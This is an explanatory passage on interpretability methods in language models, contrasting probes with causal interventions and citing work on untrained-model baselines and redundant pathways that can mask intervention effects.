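Comparing probe scores cannot show whether the model uses a property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes. An intervention tests this by changing the state and observing the output. In the negation example, a researcher could replace the part of the state that the probe reads with the corresponding part from a sentence without "not". If the model uses that part, its predictions should change as if "not" were absent.

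Intervention experiments need untrained baselines too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. They looked for a part of the model's state that encodes the order of the names. To test a candidate, they copied that part from one sentence's state into another's and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted.

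When researchers used a flexible nonlinear map to find which part of a language model's internal state to change, their interventions changed the answers as predicted in 100 per cent of cases, even in models with random weights. The map could learn to produce whatever state led to the desired answer. Linear maps came close to perfect results only in the fully trained model. An intervention is therefore better evidence of learning when the map is simple and the same search fails on untrained networks.

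A model may still use a property even if intervening on that property has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a network can contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so when a researcher disables one, another may compensate.
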